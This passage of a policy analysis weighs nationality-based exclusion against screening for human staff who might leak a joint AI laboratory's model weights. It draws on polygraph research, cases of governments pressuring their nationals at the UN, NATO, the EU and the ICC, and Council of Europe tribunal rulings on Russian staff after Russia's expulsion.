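### A laboratory of 1,000 people

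The earlier example of a laboratory with 50 staff from the hostile state compared excluding them with doing nothing. To add screening as a third option, suppose that 100 of a laboratory's 1,000 staff come from the departing state, and that one in 100 of them would leak, as would one in 1,000 of the other 900. The laboratory can expect 1.0 leakers among the 100 and 0.9 among the rest, or 1.9 in all.

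Suppose also that screening catches 80% of leakers and wrongly flags 10% of loyal staff. If the laboratory screens only the 100, it catches 0.8 leakers and wrongly flags 9.9 of the 99 loyal people. If it screens everyone, it catches about 1.5 of the 1.9 leakers and wrongly flags about 100 of the roughly 998 loyal people.

| Policy | Leakers stopped | Loyal staff removed or flagged | Chance that at least one leaker remains |
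|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| Exclude the 100 | 1.0 | 99 | 59% |
| Screen only the 100 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 67% |
| Screen everyone | 1.5 | about 100 | 32% |

The last column matters most for model weights, because a single copied file may be enough to leak them. The column assumes that people decide independently and that flagged staff lose their access.

Screening everyone affects about as many loyal people as exclusion by nationality does, but stops 50% more leakers. Flagged people can also try to clear their names, which excluded people can't do because they haven't been accused of anything. But 90 of the 100 or so flagged people come from the remaining member states, whose governments may like the policy much less when their own citizens start losing access.

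Screening only the 100 citizens of the departing state is the gentlest policy and stops nearly as many leakers as exclusion. It also makes the best use of scarce investigators because, under these assumptions, a check on one of these people is ten times as likely to find a leaker as a check on anybody else. If investigators can complete only 100 checks in the first month, they should start with this group. That is a reason to use nationality to decide the order of the checks, which does not require anyone to lose a job because of their nationality.

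A council could also screen everyone and then exclude those of the 100 who passed. This would stop another 0.2 leakers but would also remove another 89 loyal people.

### Changing the assumptions

If the 100 were no more likely to leak than their colleagues, excluding them would stop only 0.1 leakers, while screening everyone would stop 0.8. If they were five times as likely, roughly Nowrasteh's figure for all foreign-born people, excluding them would stop 0.5 and screening everyone about 1.1.

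If screening catches 80% of leakers, excluding the 100 stops more leakers than screening everyone only when the 100 are more than 36 times as likely to leak as their colleagues. Nowrasteh's ratios are 28 for people born in Russia, 42 for China and 153 for Iran, so his raw figures favour exclusion for China and Iran but not for Russia. However, his ratios compare whole populations, and none of the counts gives the ratio for colleagues who do the same job and have passed the same vetting. A laboratory whose staff all passed serious checks when they joined should expect a smaller ratio, though nobody has measured how much smaller.

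The quality of screening matters just as much. In the original example, screening everyone stops fewer leakers than exclusion if it catches less than about 53% of all leakers. Investigators will probably do worst with the departing state's citizens, whose records they can no longer obtain. If detection fell to 40% for those 100 people and stayed at 80% for the others, screening everyone would still stop 1.1 leakers, slightly more than exclusion. Screening only those 100 would stop 0.4.

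The hostile state might also respond to exclusion by recruiting among the other 900. If their rate of leaking rose from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the laboratory could expect 1.8 leakers, almost as many as before, and would have lost 99 loyal people. The atomic spies show that a state can recruit this way, but not how often it would succeed.

### Why real screening may do worse

The assumed figures of 80% and 10% are generous. The best-known assessment of what screening can do is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which reviewed lie-detector tests. These tests measure heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and the US Department of Energy was using them to look for spies in its laboratories.

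The council imagined screening 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with a polygraph more accurate than the evidence suggested was realistic. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 loyal employees (16%) would also fail. If they set it to fail fewer loyal employees, only 39 would fail, but 8 spies would pass.

With the first setting, the laboratory of 1,000 would still stop 1.5 leakers, but it would flag about 160 loyal staff instead of 100. With the second, it would flag 4 loyal staff and stop about 0.4 leakers, far fewer than exclusion would stop.

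Spies are rare, so even on the generous assumption of a 10% false alarm rate, only about one or two of the 101 people flagged would be leakers. An investigator who had cleared the first 50 might reasonably start to assume that the rest were loyal too.

Polygraphs would probably perform worse in practice than in the council's example. All 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy tested people about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. Screening has to ask vaguer questions, such as whether somebody has ever given secrets to an unauthorised person, and an honest employee may be unsure of the answer. People can also learn to alter the responses the machine records, and a hostile intelligence service has good reason to teach its agents how. Polygraph examiners argue that the studies understate accuracy because real suspects have more to lose than volunteers, but the National Research Council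 found no convincing theory or evidence for this.

One of its findings is that truthful people may show the same responses as liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe them guilty. This matters for the departing state's citizens. Dana, the hypothetical engineer whose parents live in that state, would take the test just as her colleagues had begun to doubt her. The false-alarm rate could therefore be highest among the people the laboratory most wanted to judge fairly.

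These numbers do not apply directly to background investigations, which are a different method. But the council also considered other techniques, including background checks and questionnaires, and found none shown to outperform the polygraph. It thought that combining several methods might work better, but found no serious research on whether it did. Any figure for the share of future leakers that vetting catches, whether 20% or 80%, is therefore a guess.

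The council advised the Department of Energy that, if it used the polygraph at all, it should treat a failed test only as a reason for a detailed investigation. The department later cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. If a laboratory likewise screened only the 40 or so people who could copy the weights, a test with a 10% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 4 of them, and investigators could spend weeks on each.

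## Pressure that home states put on their nationals

Screening is meant to find people who already have a reason to leak. A home state can create a reason later by pressuring someone who passed every check and never meant to betray the laboratory. Most of its methods work better on secondees, whose jobs depend on an employer at home, than on the project's own employees.

| Lever | Secondee | Project's own employee |
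|---|---|---|
| Law requiring citizens to help | The employer can add its own orders | The law alone applies |
| Family and property at home | Exposed | Just as exposed |
| Passport | Often an official one, which the state can cancel at once | Usually an ordinary one, which the state can refuse to renew |
| Pay and pension | Often come from home | Come from the project |
| Career after return | The home employer decides | Matters only to people who plan to go back |
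| Prosecution | Possible | Possible |

### China's National Intelligence Law

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law is the usual example of a legal duty to help intelligence agencies. Under Article 7, all organisations and citizens must support and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the agencies seek that help. China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, writes in its English summary that they "may require" it, while other translators write "may request".

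People disagree about how much China's intelligence law demands. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a paper published by the Government of Canada, interprets it broadly, as giving citizens a duty to cooperate with the intelligence and security agencies. Lawyers working for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, argued in 2018 that the law did not oblige it to spy on customers abroad. They could point to Article 8, which tells the agencies to respect human rights and people's lawful interests. Critics replied that such limits mean little if no court will enforce them against the security services.

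China's National Intelligence Law lets intelligence agencies work abroad but does not say whether a citizen living abroad has to help them, which is the main question for a joint project. It sets a penalty of up to 15 days' detention for obstructing intelligence officers, and criminal charges in serious cases, but no penalty for simply declining to help. There seems to be no public case of China prosecuting an employee of an international organisation for refusing.

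The law covers every Chinese citizen, however loyal to the laboratory, which is a fair point in favour of exclusion. But it does not establish which citizens the agencies actually approach, and a government can press its citizens without any such law. An engineer who became a citizen of the host state would escape the duty, because China does not recognise dual nationality, but could still be pressed through relatives in China.

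### Soviet staff at the United Nations

The Soviet Union hardly needed to threaten its citizens at the UN, because it chose them, managed them and took their pay. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985), Moscow nominated Soviet citizens for UN jobs rather than letting them apply. The KGB checked them, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved them, and the government lent them to the UN on short contracts. The report counts 773 of them across the UN system, including 69 at the IAEA.

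Soviet nationals on the UN staff reported on arrival to the Soviet mission, which gave them instructions and assessed their work. They handed their whole UN salary to a finance clerk there and received what a diplomat of the same rank earned, plus 10%. When they left, the mission also took the money they had paid into the UN pension fund. One report estimates that Moscow gained $20 million a year this way. Soviet staff had to report every contact with a foreigner, so they avoided meeting Western friends in the UN's cafés.

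The report says that about a quarter of these people were intelligence officers and that the rest had to help the KGB when it asked. Senator William Roth, a member of the committee, put the number of officers at 200 out of 800, according to the Los Angeles Times' *200 Soviets on U.N. Staff Are Spies, Report to Say* (1985). He was promoting a bill to limit their travel, which the UN would have seen as a breach of a 1947 agreement. American intelligence agencies wrote the report and did not explain how they reached the figure. They had an obvious interest in a high number, though they also named several officers and described their activities. The account of salaries and reporting is easier to accept because it does not depend on counting secret agents.

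Even this control was incomplete. Before 1954 Moscow sent few people to the UN, partly because it feared that they would defect. In 1978 Arkady Shevchenko, the most senior Soviet official there, refused an order to go home and stayed in the United States. He had already been spying for the Americans. His wife returned to Moscow and died within weeks, reportedly by suicide.

The KGB also wanted posts in the UN's personnel offices, where files showed who had debts, a failing marriage or a grievance. A joint AI project should therefore be careful about letting secondees handle its personnel records, even if they have no access to the model weights.

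### Staff who broke with their governments

Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet translator who had moved to the UN's planning office, was on secondment until 26 December 1983. On 8 February 1983 his superior told him of plans to ask for an extension. The next day Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States, and the day after that he resigned from his Soviet government posts. The UN let his contract run out. An aide to the Secretary-General told the New York Times that an extension needed Soviet consent and that "the Soviets refused".

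Yakimetz said the UN had broken a 1982 General Assembly resolution, which promised staff with five years of good service "every reasonable consideration" for a career post. The UN's tribunal ruled against him in June 1984. It held that renewing a secondment required the government's consent, and it accepted the Secretary-General's statement that he had considered Yakimetz for a career post. The tribunal did not require the Secretary-General to show when or how he had done so, according to the United Nations' summary of the case (1987).

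The International Court of Justice then reviewed the judgment for legal errors, without retrying the case. On 27 May 1987 it found none, unanimously on one question and by eleven votes to three on the other. The dissenting American judge, Schwebel (1987, *Application for Review*), thought the central question was whether Yakimetz had received the consideration he was owed. The majority added that the tribunal could not have ruled on whether a member state had broken its Charter promise not to influence staff, even with evidence that it had. So an employee whose home state applies pressure can sue the organisation for giving way, but cannot sue the state.

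Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao, three Chinese employees of the UN, did better in 1990. They transcribed speeches at UN meetings on five-year contracts marked "on secondment from the Government of China". In 1989 their department recommended them for permanent posts, but China agreed to extend their stay only until the end of the year. They told the Secretary-General that this was because they had refused repeated demands to hand over their salaries, and that three colleagues had been allowed to stay. They also said they would be in danger at home after that year's crackdown on protesters in Beijing.

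The UN refused to keep them, arguing among other things that Chinese delegates had to be confident that the reporters would record their speeches fairly. The United Nations Administrative Tribunal's *Judgement No. 482* rejected this as "arbitrary suspicions", since nobody had ever complained about their work. It also found that they had never been on genuine secondment. That would have required written terms giving them a job to return to, with promotion and pension rights, and the UN could produce none. The UN therefore had no right to rely on China's decision. The tribunal ordered the UN to give all three reporters career posts or pay each of them three years' salary, a year more than the usual maximum. It did not rule on the salary demands, because the reporters had not raised that claim in time.

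All four had resisted their governments, and the UN had dropped them. An AI project that did the same would discourage other staff from resisting. It could instead promise in advance that a secondee who breaks with the home state may compete for the project's own posts without that state's consent.

### Turkish officers at NATO

After part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow the government in July 2016, Turkey recalled many of the officers it had posted to NATO, who were effectively secondees. NPR's *Stark Choice For NATO's Turkish Officers* (2016) quotes several of them anonymously. One said that a list of 221 names in late September ended their postings. A second order a few days later added more names and required them to return at once, without stating any charges. At first they meant to go home and defend themselves, but then they heard that the authorities had arrested 17 colleagues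 who had gone.

Turkey used many forms of pressure on its officers. One wrote to his colleagues that he had lost his passport, health cover, bank accounts and pension. Another, whose name was not on any list, went to Ankara for a meeting on 12 October, and the authorities arrested him. His wife stayed in Brussels with three children and no income.

The officers' accounts are hard to check, but NATO's top commander in Europe, Curtis Scaparrotti, told reporters that he suspected none of the roughly 150 officers he had lost, about half his Turkish staff (Schultz, *Purged Turkish officers want NATO support*, 2016). Turkey had refilled about half of the posts by December (DW, *NATO*, 2016). One dismissed officer complained that Ankara now chose people for loyalty to the government rather than competence.

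*Turkey's NATO officials seek asylum in Germany* (Akal, 2016) reported that most of the Turkish personnel ordered home from NATO bases in Germany stayed. In January 2017 German media put the number of Turkish soldiers seeking asylum in Germany at around 40 (DW, *Turkish officers 'seeking asylum' in Germany*, 2017). The first approvals came in May, nearly ten months after the coup attempt (Sanderson, *Germany grants asylum to Turkish soldiers*, 2017). *Almost 200 Turks with diplomatic passports granted asylum in Germany* (Daily Sabah, 2017) reported that by September Germany had let 196 of 249 Turkish applicants with diplomatic passports stay, though not all of these were soldiers.

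The case is weak evidence about leaks, because Turkey was not asking for secrets. But a recall like this, or a selective withdrawal of clearances, leaves in place the people the home state trusts. If a state about to leave an AI project suddenly replaced its secondees, the laboratory would have more reason to worry about the new arrivals than about those who refused to go home.

The officers asked NATO for jobs that did not need a top-secret clearance, because Turkey had cancelled theirs. NATO's own civilian employees also depend on their home states for clearance. According to Van Achter, a lawyer who co-wrote a note on the subject, NATO ends an employee's contract if the home state withdraws the clearance or does not renew it. In 2014 NATO's Appeals Board held that the dismissal stays lawful even if the state later restores the clearance. A home state can therefore end an employee's career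 at NATO, or use the threat of doing so to put pressure on them.

### Hungarian approaches to EU officials

European Commission officials are employed by the Commission itself, and most have long careers in Brussels. Even so, Hungary's foreign intelligence service tried to recruit Hungarians among them in the 2010s, according to *Inside the Fall of Viktor Orbán's Secret Brussels Spy Network* (Panyi, 2025), an investigation by the Hungarian outlet Direkt36 with Belgian, German and Austrian media. The intelligence officers worked as diplomats at Hungary's mission to the EU. They used state databases to profile every Hungarian at the Commission, and after a first contact in Brussels they moved meetings to Hungary for security (XpatLoop, *Hungarian Spy Network Operating in Brussels Uncovered*, 2025).

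According to European Pravda's *Media* (2025), a former Commission employee said he had refused money from an officer known as V. V. had also suggested ways to get more Hungarians into important EU posts. The officers worked so clumsily that they were exposed, and the network collapsed.

The journalists relied on unnamed insiders, but the Commission has since confirmed the outline of their account. According to bne IntelliNews' *EU investigation confirms spy network at Hungarian diplomatic mission in Brussels* (2026), an internal report of April 2026, seen by Politico, concluded that Hungarian intelligence officers had worked at the mission between 2013 and 2016 and had mainly approached Hungarian staff. The number who agreed to help is not public. Staff who refused have more reason to talk to journalists than those who accepted, so the published cases probably make the staff look more resistant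 than they were.

Hungary was a member in good standing throughout. A rule that applied only after a member turned hostile would have come too late.

### Americans at the International Criminal Court

The United States is not a member of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and similar offences. In November 2024 the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and on 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on the court's officials. By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven judges and prosecutors, starting with the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, who is British.

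None of the eleven is American, but the order also put the court's American employees at risk. It bars Americans from providing services to anyone under sanctions, and those who wilfully breach it face up to 20 years in prison. An American lawyer who wrote a memo for Khan might have been committing a crime. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that American staff had been warned they could face arrest if they went home, and that six senior officials had left the court because of the sanctions. Eric Iverson, an American prosecutor working on crimes in Darfur, sued the US government for protection. In July a federal judge in Maine blocked enforcement against two American human-rights advocates who had worked with the prosecutor's office but were not employees of the court. She found that the order probably violated their right to free speech.

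These employees had the independence that Hammarskjöld wanted, with contracts and salaries from the court and nothing to fear from an employer at home. But their government made part of their ordinary work a possible crime, without asking them for secrets or accusing them of disloyalty, and the court could not protect them from that.

A state that had left an AI project could forbid its citizens to work there. Some would resign, so the laboratory would lose them without having excluded anybody. Others would stay and give up visits home, which might be good evidence of their loyalty. But they would risk prosecution, and their government could offer not to prosecute them in return for a file from the laboratory.

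### How often pressure works

Nobody knows how often staff give in, because successful pressure usually stays secret. Coercion has nearly disappeared from Herbig's series of American spies, which is mildly reassuring. But most of those spies lived out of reach of the state they served, so the series is weaker evidence about staff whose own government is pressuring them.

Most of the Turkish officers ordered home from Germany refused, which is the closest thing to a count of how often staff resist their home state. But obeying would probably have meant prison. Refusing to spy is a different decision, because someone who secretly copies a file for a home intelligence service can go on living as before. Soviet control seems to have worked on most staff most of the time, but it depended on Moscow choosing them, rotating them and taking their pay. Moscow could not have done this with staff whom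 the UN recruited itself.

### What could reduce it

A right to stay in the host state probably helps most, because it lets people refuse a recall. The Chinese reporters' permission to live in the United States ended with their jobs, and the Turkish officers in Germany waited months for an answer. The host of an AI project could promise residence in advance to any employee or secondee whose home state turned hostile, even if that person no longer had the job. It could also issue travel documents to anyone whose government had cancelled their passport.

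Moving relatives is harder. A spouse and children usually live with the employee, but parents and siblings do not, and a hostile state may refuse to let them leave. Dana's parents, the retired teachers in the departing state, may not want to leave. An offer to move them could also draw attention to them, so the laboratory would do better to make it while relations were still good. If 40 people can copy the weights and a tenth of them come from the departing state, the host would need to take in only four families.

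Visits home are a particular risk, and Dana goes home every summer. The Hungarian officers preferred to meet their contacts in Hungary, and the Turkish officer who went to Ankara did not come back. The laboratory could ask staff with access to the weights to report trips home beforehand, and warn them not to go once a dispute begins. It should also pay staff their salaries and pensions directly, and ask secondees whether they have to hand over any of the money to their home state.

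Confidential reporting costs little, but staff have to believe it is safe. Direkt36 says the EU and Belgian authorities had known about the Hungarian operation for years before it published its story. The Commission opened its inquiry only after the story appeared. An employee who reports an approach and sees nothing happen may not report the next one. The laboratory could tell the employee what it has done, keep the report from the home state and, if the pressure continues, temporarily move the employee away from the weights at the same pay. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these measures reduces leaks.

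## Contract and residence rights after a state leaves

An employee who refuses to help a hostile home state still needs a job and permission to live near that job. Once the state has left the project, both may depend on the kind of contract the employee signed. The Council of Europe, for example, had about a hundred Russian citizens on its staff when it ended Russia's membership on 16 March 2022, and several of them challenged its later decisions before its own administrative tribunal.

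According to a memorandum the Council of Europe circulated in March 2022, a state's rights and obligations under the Council's Statute lapse when its membership ends. Russia was therefore no longer bound by its promise not to influence the staff.

### Who could stay

In September 2022 the Council of Europe employed 98 Russian citizens, 31 of whom had no other citizenship, according to its Committee of Ministers' *Termination of contracts of citizens of the Russian Federation following the cessation* (2022). The 98 made up about one in twenty of its staff, and twelve of them held grade A4 or higher, which includes heads of division.

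The Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, had announced her policy on 20 April, five weeks after the expulsion. She let every contract run to its end, and what happened next depended on the contract and on whether the person had a second citizenship.

| Staff member | Contract | Policy from April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Russian citizen only | Fixed-term | Works until the contract runs out, with no renewal |
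| Citizen of Russia and of a member state | Fixed-term | Remains eligible for renewal |
| Russian citizen, with or without a second citizenship | Open-ended | Keeps the job |

In April, 31 people who were only Russian had fixed-term contracts, and 17 of them worked at the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the Council. (The September figure is also 31, but several of these contracts had ended by then, so it must describe a different group.)

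The policy followed contract law and depended little on how much harm each employee could cause. Assistant lawyers on two-year contracts had to leave, while the head of internal audit, who was both Russian and French, stayed. The policy was also slow to take effect, and one Russian employee's contract ran until 31 August 2023, more than 17 months after the expulsion. An AI laboratory that let contracts expire like this would have to cut off the affected employees' access to its model weights long before the last contract ended.

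### Why a renewal counted as a new appointment

Four of the assistant lawyers took the Secretary General to the Council of Europe Administrative Tribunal, which ruled in April 2023 in *Olga Orekhova and Others v. Secretary General of the Council of Europe*. Their contracts were due to run from September 2020 to August 2022, but lawyers in their position usually stayed for four years. All four had passed probation, and a director at the Court had written that in normal circumstances they would have stayed.

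Under the staff regulations, only citizens of a member state were "eligible for appointment". The lawyers argued that this applied only to recruitment, which the rules defined as an appointment after an external competition. They had won their competitions while Russia was a member. They also pointed out that the rule on renewals listed the organisation's needs, its funding and the person's performance, but not citizenship.

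The tribunal disagreed. It reasoned that employers use fixed-term contracts partly to check, when one expires, whether the person still meets the conditions for the job, and that the contract would lose this purpose if citizenship mattered only once. The rule on renewals also required the Secretary General to consider "at least" the three listed criteria, which left room for others. Because citizenship is a matter of fact, with nothing to assess, she had to refuse renewal.

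The tribunal overstated the argument about purpose, since organisations also use fixed-term contracts because their funding is uncertain or they want regular turnover. But the lawyers' reading would have let the Council sign new contracts for years with people it could no longer recruit.

The lawyers also claimed discrimination. The tribunal replied that an international organisation may require its staff to be citizens of its member states, as NATO, the OECD and the EU do. It found that the lawyers were not in the same position as colleagues who met this condition, or as Russians with open-ended contracts, who needed no renewal. The first comparison is nearly circular, because the only relevant difference between the lawyers and a French colleague was citizenship, the basis of their complaint. In the Council's favour, the condition was decades old and applied to everyone, so it was not introduced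 to remove Russians.

The condition also applied to applicants. The Council of Europe Administrative Tribunal's *Activity Report 2023* (2024) describes the case of Dmitry Gurin, who had already passed the written examination for a post when Russia's membership ended. The tribunal allowed the Council to drop him because the competition was meant to fill posts and the Council could no longer appoint him to one.

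A second citizenship kept people eligible but did not guarantee them a job. Elena Izyumenko, another assistant lawyer, was French as well as Russian. The Council did not renew her contract, saying the Court needed fewer lawyers for Russian cases. New cases against Russia had fallen by more than half from the same months of 2021. A colleague who also had two citizenships got a five-month extension because her experience suited a short-term need. In *Elena Izyumenko v. Secretary General of the Council of Europe*, decided in June 2023, the Council of Europe Administrative Tribunal accepted the Council's explanation and held that it had no duty to look for another post for her. In an AI laboratory, staff who handle relations with the departing state could lose their jobs in the same way, but an engineer's skills would still be useful.

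### What the employer owed people it could not keep

International organisations have a duty of care, which requires them to treat staff with consideration and warn them of decisions that may harm them. Natalia Zaytseva, a Russian lawyer, argued that the Council had breached this duty. The Council's appointments board recommended confirming her in her job on 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion. The personnel department then suspended the renewal and told her on 12 May that her contract would end on 31 May. She was bringing up two children alone in Strasbourg while her partner lived abroad.

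The Council of Europe Administrative Tribunal found no breach in *Natalia Zaytseva v. Secretary General of the Council of Europe*, also from June 2023. The Council had warned in a note of 25 February that it would not normally renew such contracts, and the tribunal thought it reasonable to wait until the Secretary General had settled a policy for everyone. The Council had missed the two-month notice period but paid Zaytseva two months' salary instead. An earlier answer would not have helped her keep the job, because she would still have held only Russian nationality on 1 June.

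But she was about to become a citizen of another member state by marrying her partner, and had asked for unpaid leave until September 2024 so that she could stay on the staff in the meantime. The Council refused because leave cannot outlast the contract, and the tribunal agreed. A joint AI project could, for example, have a rule that suspends the contract, without pay or access, for up to two years while a staff member applies for citizenship. This would cost the project very little money, though it would have to keep the post open or promise a similar one.

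The hardest case was *I. S. v. Secretary General of the Council of Europe* (2024), before the Council of Europe Administrative Tribunal. I.S. had worked at the Court's registry since 2014 on successive fixed-term contracts. Under new staff regulations from January 2023, such contracts were to become open-ended after four years, subject to conditions about money, skills and performance, but not citizenship. I.S. asked for the conversion. The tribunal held that a conversion also requires a new contract, so the reasoning about renewals applied.

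I.S. had lost their income, pension rights and French residence permit, along with the chance of gaining the French citizenship they had applied for in 2022. They also feared prosecution in Russia because of their work. The Secretary General answered that nothing showed a return to Russia was imminent or likely, and that only the French authorities could decide who stayed in France. The tribunal treated the losses as the inevitable effects of a job ending lawfully, so the Council was not liable for them. It did not decide whether the danger in Russia was real. It held that the duty of care does not oblige an organisation to offer anyone a contract, and noted that I.S. had not asked for any other kind of protection.

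That last point leaves some room for a better-prepared claim. Without needing a new contract, a person in the same position could ask the organisation to support a residence application, confirm in writing what work they had done, or help them find a job in another member state. A laboratory that wants its staff to resist pressure from home would do well to offer such help before anyone sues, because colleagues will notice what happens to the people who leave.

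Secondees may not have access to a tribunal. The Council's rules gave them no right to appeal, and their secondment agreements required disputes to go to arbitration between the Council and the state that had lent them. In January 2023 the tribunal heard a seconded official's claim anyway, because the official could not start the arbitration, but rejected it on the merits. Arbitration between a laboratory and a hostile state would help a secondee who had fallen out with that state even less, so the project should give secondees access to its tribunal from the start.

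### How the Council moved its permanent staff

Russians with open-ended contracts kept their jobs, and some member states objected. On 15 March 2023 the Committee of Ministers invited Pejčinović Burić to manage the risks in sensitive positions, including the risk that someone might pressure the people who held them. According to Pollez, the member states had asked for a risk analysis of every Russian employee, which was due on 1 July.

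She had her administration assess jobs instead of people, scoring each post on factors such as management and financial responsibility, political visibility, outside contacts, the importance of its decisions and access to sensitive information. It did not look into anyone's relatives, debts or travel, the main concerns of the American clearance guidelines. On 14 June she told the ministers that she had made 53 transfers or secondments since the beginning of the year, and that none of them called anyone's integrity into question. The moves involved staff of several nationalities, and she promised to extend the exercise to all senior and middle managers.

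Three of the people she moved appealed in *E.T. and Others v. Secretary General of the Council of Europe* (2024), which the Council of Europe Administrative Tribunal decided on the same day as I.S.'s case. All three were dual Russian and French nationals who had worked for the Council since 2004 or earlier and held A4 posts. One ran a legal division, one was deputy to the director of political affairs, and one headed internal audit. In May 2023 the Council moved two of them to its directorate for the quality of medicines and one to its culture and heritage division. The new jobs were lower-graded, but all three kept their grade and pay.

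The three staff members argued that the Council had singled them out for their citizenship and never checked whether anyone could put pressure on them. The Secretary General replied that she had deliberately not investigated them, because doing so would have intruded on their private lives and contradicted her trust in their loyalty. She added that an investigation would not have solved the problem she saw, which was outsiders' distrust of Russians in those posts. She accepted that the complaints she had received about the three were unfounded.

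The tribunal found that citizenship had a "fundamental bearing" on the transfers and that the measures had mostly affected Russians, but it still ruled for the Council. It considered it reasonable to start with Russians in sensitive posts because member states kept questioning whether Russians should work there at all. It also held that the "mere perception" that someone might influence a staff member could damage the organisation's reputation, and that this was enough to justify the transfers. The tribunal called the transfers severe but proportionate, because nobody has a right to a particular job and the three staff members had kept their grade and pay. The transfers were also temporary. One of the three returned to an A4 post in January 2024, and the Council had to move the other two to suitable posts when these became available.

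The appellants did win half their legal costs. They first saw the scores for their jobs during the lawsuit, and the tribunal thought that if they had seen them earlier, they might have prepared a better case or not sued at all.

This judgment is in tension with the Rosescu case of 1980, in which the ILO's tribunal held that an organisation may not end someone's employment merely to please a government. Pejčinović Burić told her organisation's tribunal that the transfers were partly meant to make member states accept her decision to keep Russian staff. An important difference is that Rosescu lost his job and the three transferred staff did not. But if a perceived risk is enough to justify a transfer, a government can create that justification by making a complaint, even a false one.

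The tribunal also said that the Council had analysed each case carefully, citing other Russians at A4 or above who had kept their posts. The Staff Committee, which represents employees, saw their retention as a sign of inconsistency. Both interpretations are hard to check because the Council scored the posts and, by its own account, did not assess the people in them.

A joint AI project could copy much of this. Access to model weights comes with particular posts, so the project could quickly identify the sensitive ones by scoring posts, without asking anyone about their parents. Keeping the transfers temporary would be harder. Two of the three were still in lower-graded jobs after ten months, and a dispute between governments can last many years. If nearly all of a laboratory's senior posts were sensitive, a vacancy open to the hostile state's citizens might never arise, and a tribunal might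 then take a less favourable view.

### The power to dismiss

While these cases were under way, the Council changed its rules so that the Secretary General may dismiss confirmed staff if their state ceases to be a member. It must have done so between September 2022, when Zaytseva's appeal relied on the absence of such a rule, and March 2023, when Latvia's foreign minister cited the new rule in demanding that the Russian staff leave.

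The tribunal has treated the ban on renewal as automatic, but it has not ruled on whether dismissal could be automatic too. It mentioned the new power to dismiss only in passing, in Zaytseva's case, and said that ending a contract early and declining to renew it are different situations under different rules. The Council of Europe Administrative Tribunal's *Activity Report 2024* lists seven judgments from that year, none concerning a dismissal under the new rule. Pejčinović Burić told the tribunal that she had kept Russians with open-ended contracts despite repeated demands to dismiss them.

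Anyone she dismissed would have had several arguments against the dismissal. Under the rule, she "may" end the contract, which suggests she has to weigh each case. Russia left before the change, so employees could object that the Council was applying a new ground for dismissal to an earlier event. It is also unclear whether the rule covers people who are also citizens of a remaining member state. A clause in every contract from the start would avoid the timing problem, and it could also state what happens to dual citizens and what compensation people receive.

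### Other organisations that lost a member

The League of Nations required two years' notice of withdrawal. Germany gave notice in October 1933 and Italy in December 1937. The most senior German and Italian officials left soon after their governments announced the withdrawal, while a few Germans in lower posts seem to have stayed. Italy is the more worrying example for a laboratory because it was still a member when the League imposed economic sanctions on it in 1935 for invading Ethiopia, and an Italian, Massimo Pilotti, was one of the League's deputy secretaries-general. A rule that took effect when a state left would not have applied to him then.

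In 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing and expelled the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek's government in Taiwan. The decision did not mention the Secretariat's staff. China remained a member, so Chinese staff who had joined under the old government were still citizens of a member state on paper, and there seems to have been no mass dismissal. New applicants from Taiwan have found it much harder to join, because the UN does not recognise their government or its passports.

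Brexit is closer to the Council of Europe's situation, because the EU also requires its officials to be citizens of a member state. Its staff regulations allow an institution to make officials resign if they lose that citizenship, but also allow exceptions. In March 2018 the European Commission decided not to force out its British officials except in cases such as a conflict of interest. Many had become citizens of another member state, often Belgium. People on temporary contracts had less security, and the Commission considered them case by case. In 2022 the EU's General Court ruled against a British employee of an EU mission in Somalia whose contract had ended because of Brexit, and the Council of Europe's tribunal cited that judgment in support of its own.

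The EU's governments were less generous to Eleanor Sharpston, a British advocate general who advised the judges of the EU's Court of Justice. They held that her mandate had ended with British membership and replaced her in September 2020, about a year before her term was due to finish. She went to court and lost. Her position was more political than an official's because governments had appointed her. The directors of a joint AI project might lose their posts in the same way, even if its engineers had secure contracts.

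The United States gave notice to the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2025 and left a year later. President Trump's order recalled American government personnel and contractors working with the organisation, so the secondees went home. Americans whom WHO employed directly could stay, because its constitution encourages recruiting from as many countries as possible but does not require staff to be citizens of a member state. WHO does not seem to have dismissed anyone for being American. But after losing funding from the United States, its largest contributor, WHO planned to cut nearly a quarter of its workforce, and many people of all nationalities lost their jobs.

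A joint AI project would have to choose between these models when it wrote its staff rules. WHO's approach protects staff best and gives the laboratory no legal grounds to let them go when a state leaves. Under a citizenship condition like the Council's, the laboratory could let fixed-term staff go without accusing them of anything, but it would also lose good engineers after a harmless departure. The EU's combination of a condition and a power to make exceptions is more flexible, but its results depend on who decides. The Commission kept its British officials when nobody thought Britain would use them as spies.

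### Permission to live near the work

The special card that lets staff of an international organisation live in the host state normally ends with the job. Citizens of the host state need no card, and citizens of other EU countries can normally live in France without one. Losing the card therefore mostly affects the departing state's citizens and other staff from outside the EU.

The Council gave Zaytseva one month after her contract ended to return her French permit, half the time staff in Geneva get. She could have asked for more time but did not. Anyone who wants to stay longer needs another ground for residence, such as a new job with a work permit, marriage, study or asylum. I.S. told the tribunal that they had no permit to work for a private employer and no relevant experience, and that their nationality kept them out of other international organisations. Asylum might have been open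 to someone who had worked on human-rights cases against Russia, but applicants can wait many months for an answer, as the Turkish officers in Germany did.

The three managers who appealed against their transfers had no such worries, because they were French. In Strasbourg, a second citizenship kept people eligible for a contract and let them stay in the country without one. I.S. had applied for French citizenship before their job ended, and Zaytseva was acquiring another citizenship, but neither had it when their contract ran out. A laboratory could encourage staff with access to its weights to apply for a second citizenship as soon as they qualify, although some states, including China, take away the citizenship of people who acquire another.

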